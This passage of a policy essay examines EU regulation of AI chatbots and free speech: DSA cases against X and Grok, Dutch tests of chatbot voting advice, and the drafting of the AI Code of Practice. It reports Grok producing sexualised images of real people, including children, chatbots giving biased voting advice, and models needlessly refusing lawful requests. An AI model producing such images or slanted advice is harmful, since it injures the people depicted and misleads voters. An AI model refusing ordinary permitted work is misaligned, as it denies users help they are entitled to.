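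Critics can also reply that looking at fines misses informal pressure, which works without them. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by the Republican-majority judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives, makes this case. It cites an EU handbook on "borderline content" in relation to violent extremism, with categories such as "political satire" and "meme subculture", and argues that the EU's voluntary codes on hate speech and disinformation were voluntary only in name. The report is partisan, and a category in a handbook is not an order to delete anything. But the committee is right that a list of fines cannot show what companies removed to avoid one. The Breton letters, for example, were a form of pressure that never led to a formal decision on the content in question.

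The courts can still correct the Commission. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. A Commission spokesperson replied that it enforces the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". That assurance is weak evidence, since a spokesperson would give it whether or not it were true, but the Commission now has to persuade judges of it.

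### Grok as a test

The Commission's action on Grok is its most prominent DSA case about a chatbot. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress real people in photos, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission opened proceedings on 26 January 2026 and, in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), gave manipulated sexual images as an example of the illegal content at issue. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

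So far this looks like enforcement against illegal content, not opinion. The scope is slightly wider, because it also covers gender-based violence and harm to mental well-being, which can both involve legal material. In September 2025, the Commission also asked X about antisemitic content from Grok, according to the press release text carried by IT-Online. Some antisemitic statements, such as Holocaust denial, are crimes in many EU countries, while others are legal. But when the Commission opened the case four months later, it focused mainly on the sexual images.

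This is a point in the Commission's favour, but the case was an easy one because almost nobody defends such images as free speech. It cannot show how the Commission would treat a chatbot that argues against immigration. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, fears that American pressure could weaken enforcement even in this case. X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item", yet the case was still open in December 2026. Politics can make an enforcer too lenient as well as too strict, but the group writes almost entirely about the risk of excessive strictness.

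### Elections and voting advice

An enforcer with political interests would have the strongest motive to interfere during elections. In *The AI Election Panic*, Calvet-Bademunt (2025) argues that officials and journalists greatly overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, had compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb". After the elections, the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed results in the UK, France, the European elections or the United States. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections and found that half of the content was not deceptive, and that the deceptive half mostly reached people already inclined to believe it.

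Other researchers Calvet-Bademunt cites found that Photoshop and ordinary video editing remained cheap and about as effective as AI. Fakes made with these tools would probably fall outside the AI Act's definition for the same reason as the protest flyer. But he concedes that data were scarce and that the conclusions may need updating as the technology changes. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024. His evidence is also mostly about content that circulated in public, so it would rarely include private conversations in which a chatbot tells someone how to vote.

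In October 2025, before the national elections, the Dutch Data Protection Authority tested several chatbots as voting advisers, including those of OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. It warned that they were "unreliable and clearly biased" because their recommendations favoured certain parties, and suggested that such advice may breach the AI Act. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt replied that Europeans already read partisan newspapers and watch partisan talk shows, and asked why a chatbot should meet a stricter standard of neutrality. They also doubted that anyone can measure neutrality without bias, and compared the warning to the Trump administration's complaints about "woke AI".

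The comparison with newspapers is imperfect because someone who buys a left-wing newspaper usually knows its slant, whereas a chatbot presents its recommendation as an answer to the voter's own views. A single popular model can also give the same slanted advice to a very large number of voters, in conversations that rival parties can't see or answer. Some of the bias may also be plain error. If a voter lists ten opinions that all match a small party's programme, and the chatbot recommends a large party that shares only four of them, anyone can show that the advice is bad by comparing the programmes, without a theory of neutrality.

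Bad voting advice is not necessarily a systemic risk. A weaker model would probably match voters with parties even less accurately, so the problem does not seem specific to advanced capabilities. To treat it as one, the Dutch authority would have to rely on the models' reach or on a loose reading of the definition of systemic risk. A nervous provider might also refuse even to compare two parties on pensions. Correcting the errors, admitting uncertainty and pointing users to the parties' own programmes would be much less restrictive.

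Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt also warn about what a less liberal government might do with vague powers. They mention a Turkish court that partially blocked Grok in July 2025 after it insulted President Erdoğan and others. The case is a good example of political censorship of a chatbot, but the court acted on insults rather than anything like systemic risk, so a government that wants to silence a chatbot may not need a vague clause to do it.

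The Dutch authority passed its findings to the Commission, which could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, writing a few weeks later, mention no response from the Commission. None of the DSA fines on X, AliExpress and Temu concerned voting advice. If the Commission takes up the question, the DSA may be easier to apply to ChatGPT's search answers than the AI Act, because it lists elections among the risks it covers and doesn't require anyone to show that the risk comes from advanced capabilities.

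## The safeguards the group asked for, and what the EU adopted

By November 2024 it was too late to change the wording of the AI Act, so Calvet-Bademunt turned to the Code of Practice, whose first draft was about to appear. He expected providers to follow the Code closely even though it is voluntary, and doubted they would depart from it to defend unpopular speech. If he was right, providers would probably not build a safeguard into their chatbots unless the Code included it.

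### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They wrote the text with comments from about 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, civil society groups and representatives of EU governments. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means and how companies should govern it.

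The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), participants had 19 days to comment on the March draft, and the experts hoped to finish in May. The final text came out on 10 July. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 experts wrote it.

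In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers objected that the process had no structured rules, too many participants and too little time, and that many of the academics in charge had no legal expertise. He also thought the third draft created duties that are not in the Act, such as outside risk assessments before a model's release. Anyone who believes that limits on speech need a clear legal basis has reason to share his concerns.

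Calvet-Bademunt appealed to "all of us involved in the Code of Practice", which sounds as if he took part himself. No public record confirming this has turned up, nor have any comments on the drafts from him or The Future of Free Speech, which lists none among its AI publications. But participants sent their feedback through an online platform, so he may have commented without publishing anything. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, did publish its submission on the first draft, and Laura Lazaro Cabrera of its European office has written about taking part.

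### Free expression on the list of risks

Calvet-Bademunt wanted the experts on risk identification to give freedom of expression explicit weight. The Commission's public consultation that summer had referred to fundamental rights but not to expression. Naming it could affect how a provider deals with the risk that extremists will use its chatbot to write recruitment material. If the provider lists only that risk, a filter that blocks every question about recruitment would seem successful. Adding the loss of lawful speech to the list would require the provider to consider how the filter affects, for example, a teacher who wants to show a class how such recruitment works.

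The final text does mention free expression. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out two ways in which signatories must identify systemic risks. Four risks are compulsory for every model in the upper tier:

1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes an attack or accident easier to cause, or worse.
2. **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
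3. **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
4. **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, among large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The provider must also compile its own list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples that include major accidents, privacy, non-human welfare and "freedom of expression and information". A risk on the provider's list counts as systemic only if it meets the conditions in Article 3(65), including the link to the most advanced capabilities.

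That condition makes the mention much weaker, because needless refusals don't meet it. A provider could consider them briefly and drop them. A better candidate for a systemic risk to expression would be a model that lets a government read millions of private messages in dozens of languages, understand the jokes and identify dissidents. That would be a grave threat to free speech, but the group has been writing about a different one.

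### "Hateful" and "radicalising"

In November 2025, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt complained that the Code lists "radicalising" and "hateful" content as potential risks. They thought the words could cover legitimate opinions on immigration, Gaza or gender identity. Both words appear in the phrase "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content", in the same sentence as the mention of free expression.

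The words are loose. The Code's glossary doesn't define "radicalising", and a film about slaughterhouses can radicalise people into veganism. "False" content can presumably be lawful, as in Recital 110, and the word is at least as broad as the two the group picked out.

But the duty attached to these words is to consider a risk, not to remove content. Suppose a user asks for the strongest case for halving immigration. The provider has to consider hateful content when it compiles its list, and then check whether the risk is systemic. Like the protest flyer, an essay against immigration doesn't meet that test, because writing one doesn't take an advanced model. The provider describes its reasoning to the AI Office and doesn't have to do anything further about such essays. Further duties apply only if the provider finds a systemic risk. It must then test the model for that risk, decide how much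 risk is acceptable and take measures if the model exceeds the limit.

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt don't mention these steps, or that free expression is on the same list. Their criticism of the drafting is fair, but they overstate the effect of the two words. The Code's preamble lends their complaint some support, because it endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Good data on what radicalises people are hard to find, so a cautious compliance officer might keep the risk on the list.

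The group would have had a stronger case against "harmful manipulation", because assessing that risk is compulsory. Election campaigns also try to persuade large populations, and a party that asks a chatbot for one pension leaflet for nurses and another for farmers is using personalised targeting. "Strategic distortion" ought to exclude honest leaflets, but the definition doesn't explain where persuasion becomes distortion. Signatories must also set measurable tiers for this risk based on the model's capabilities, so they will probably measure how well the model changes people's minds. A model that argues well for lawful opinions could therefore score high.

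### Narrower ways to reduce a risk

Calvet-Bademunt also asked that model-level restrictions go no further than necessary. This matters because other firms' products tend to inherit the refusals of the model they are built on. If a developer trains a model to refuse anything about nerve agents, a historian of the 1995 Tokyo subway attack may get no help from any app that uses it. Refusing only requests about how to produce nerve agents would not affect her work.

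Samwald and colleagues accept this idea in the Code's preamble, where they say mitigation should be proportionate to the risk and favour targeted methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". The measures themselves are less demanding on this point. Providers need "appropriate" mitigations that hold up when people try to get round them, such as "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses". Providers test whether a mitigation works as planned, whether people can defeat it and whether it might stop working later, but the listed checks don't include counting the lawful requests it blocks. The Code does tell test teams to look for refusals, but only because a refusal can make a dangerous model seem less capable than it is.

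Calvet-Bademunt prefers three alternatives to suppressing misinformation and hate speech: warning people about a misleading claim before they see it, correcting it afterwards, and answering hateful speech with arguments. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for proof that postal-vote fraud decided an election, it could explain the allegation and what the recounts found instead of refusing. The Code's examples of safety mitigations don't include this approach, but the list is open-ended and providers are free to adopt it. The approach can go wrong if the model argues against the user instead of doing what the user asked.

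He also asked that researchers and journalists be able to use AI models to study controversial topics. A reporter might need a chatbot to translate a neo-Nazi leaflet and explain its coded phrases. The Code contains generous rules on access, but they are meant to help outsiders find systemic risks in the models and wouldn't help this reporter. Providers generally have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safety measures. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

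### Usage policies and open models

The group's request for clear usage policies is addressed mainly to companies. Calvet-Bademunt developed it in *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*, a 2026 position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. He turns the three-part test into a checklist for company rules on disinformation, using the version in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty.

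Suppose a policy bans "misleading content about elections". A user can't tell whether that covers satire or an exaggerated campaign promise, and the rule doesn't specify any harm. A ban on trying to keep people from voting by giving false information about when and where to vote is much clearer and protects other people's rights. The provider should then ask whether a milder response than refusal, such as giving the correct date, would work.

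Calvet-Bademunt applied his checklist to the public policies of eight leading providers as of 21 January 2026. He found vague prohibitions, poorly explained harms and little discussion of less restrictive alternatives. The Code was half a year old by then, and he and colleagues had counted more than 20 signatories in October 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. So the Code had apparently done little to make usage policies clearer.

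Signatories must tell the AI Office which topics their model is meant to refuse and share its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins. A regulator concerned about over-restriction could use the list of topics to detect it, but a commissioner like Breton could use the list to press companies to refuse more topics.

The group also wants the EU to encourage open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and a wide variety of providers. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues argue that this would limit the influence of a few companies over ideas and information. If the leading chatbots all refused to write satire about a head of state, for example, a magazine could run an open model on its own computers and retrain it to write some. Companies that release open models may still restrict their own chatbots. The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot refused requests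 about subjects sensitive in China, although other developers can change the open models the company releases.

The Code's drafters worry about that same freedom. They treat how easily people can remove a model's guardrails as a possible source of systemic risk, and one of their suggested mitigations is to withhold the model's parameters at first. The group's argument is convincing for satire but not for help with a biological weapon, because one model that gives the instructions is dangerous even if a thousand others refuse. Neither the Act nor the Code treats open models more leniently on speech than on weapons. An open model in the upper tier has the same systemic-risk duties as a closed one.

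### The fight over the third draft

Other defenders of fundamental rights wanted a longer list of compulsory risks. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) objected that the experts had focused on "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" and neglected existing harms to fundamental rights. The drafts divided risks into two tiers. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) reported in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that, in the third draft, the experts changed the name of the second tier from "additional" to "optional" and moved discrimination into it. Only the four risks in the final Code remained compulsory.

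The experts reasoned that systemic risks must come from the most advanced capabilities and that other laws deal better with the rest. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) contains the most detailed reply. CDT argued that scale matters as well as novelty, because a flaw in a model that underlies many products harms far more people than the same flaw in a little-used one. Other laws also leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems rather than models, and the DSA's risk duties cover only the largest platforms and search engines. CDT also pointed to research suggesting that larger models can understand African American English better and yet be more prejudiced against it. If so, at least one risk to fundamental rights grows with a model's capabilities.

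In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen, civil society participants protested that the draft had also made it voluntary to assess the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to her too, among them Brando Benifei, who had steered it through the European Parliament. They said they had never intended the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary. In their view, the experts had confused the question of which models belong in the upper tier with the question of which risks the providers of those models must assess. They argued that advanced capabilities were relevant to deciding which models belong in the tier, but should not limit which risks providers must assess. The harms they had in mind included a provider restricting freedom of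 information.

If the negotiators' letter is right, the condition that keeps the protest flyer out of the definition excludes very little, and the definition is almost as broad as Calvet-Bademunt feared. The wording of Article 3(65) supports the experts' reading, but a court might still give some weight to what lawmakers intended.

The optional tier contained both freedom of expression and "hateful, radicalising, or false content", so people who all care about rights could disagree about whether the change was good. For example, a model might mistake a minority's slang for abuse and refuse to help people who use it. CDT, which worries that companies will neglect harm, wants providers to be required to test for that, and the third draft would not have required it. But the draft would also have put less pressure on providers to show what they do about hateful content, giving them less reason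 to install the crude filter that misreads the slang. The Future of Free Speech, which worries that companies will overreact to harm, seems not to have commented publicly on the third draft. Judging by its argument, it should probably have welcomed the change, even though free expression would have become optional too.

The experts partly accommodated the critics in the final text. Signatories must consider the wider types of risk, but the link to advanced capabilities is still a condition. The negotiators had urged Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed it as adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

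### Copyright filters

Some pressure to filter lawful speech comes from outside the systemic-risk rules. The second draft contained a measure against overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it may reproduce parts of it. The measure would have required providers to make their best efforts to prevent output "identical or recognizably similar" to protected works. De Cock (2025), in *From Upload to Output Filters?*, warned that this could amount to a copyright filter on everything a chatbot writes. De Cock is a lobbyist whose clients include tech companies, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

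EU copyright law has an exception for parody, which has to resemble the work it imitates. If someone asks for new words to a famous song to mock a minister, the result should be recognisably similar to the original. A filter can't determine whether the exception applies, because it acts before anyone has used the text. De Cock added that a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person in private, whereas platforms' upload filters check material on its way to the public. She cited Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt on chatbots' existing tendency to refuse requests, and wanted the experts to delete the measure.

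They rewrote the measure instead. The final Code requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against output that reproduces protected training content, as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. This wording is better for parodists than "recognizably similar". A provider could comply partly by removing duplicates from its training data, which makes copying less likely, but it could also still install a filter. Unlike the measures on systemic risk, this one applies to signatories in both tiers.

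Liability law could have a similar effect. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues believe might have led companies to censor their models in advance. But new product liability rules, due to take effect in December 2026, make developers strictly liable for harm caused by defective software, including medically recognised psychological harm. The group does not oppose these rules but asks for an interpretation that doesn't scare companies into withholding legitimate information.

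### The 2026 amendments

By November 2025, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt had gone beyond asking for safeguards and saw the coming simplification of the AI Act as a chance to "narrow or remove" the systemic-risk provisions in both the Act and the DSA. Narrowing the AI Act could, for example, mean keeping the Code's four compulsory risks and dropping "society as a whole". Removing the provisions would also end the legal duty to check whether a model helps people build biological weapons, and they don't say what should replace that duty.

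Other free-speech advocates wanted lawmakers to keep the Act as it was. In Amnesty International's *AI Omnibus deal lawmakers should reject a rollback of AI safeguards* (2026), a coalition that included ARTICLE 19 and Access Now urged lawmakers to reject the text agreed on 7 May 2026, arguing that it weakened the Act. ARTICLE 19 and The Future of Free Speech had both signed the 2023 letter against Breton's reading of the DSA, so they shared a concern about interference by a commissioner, but they disagreed about cutting back the AI Act.

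Parliament adopted the omnibus in June. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes its changes as "more cosmetic than real". The omnibus left the definition of systemic risk and the related duties unchanged, but it widened the AI Office's remit, giving more power to an enforcer the group distrusts.
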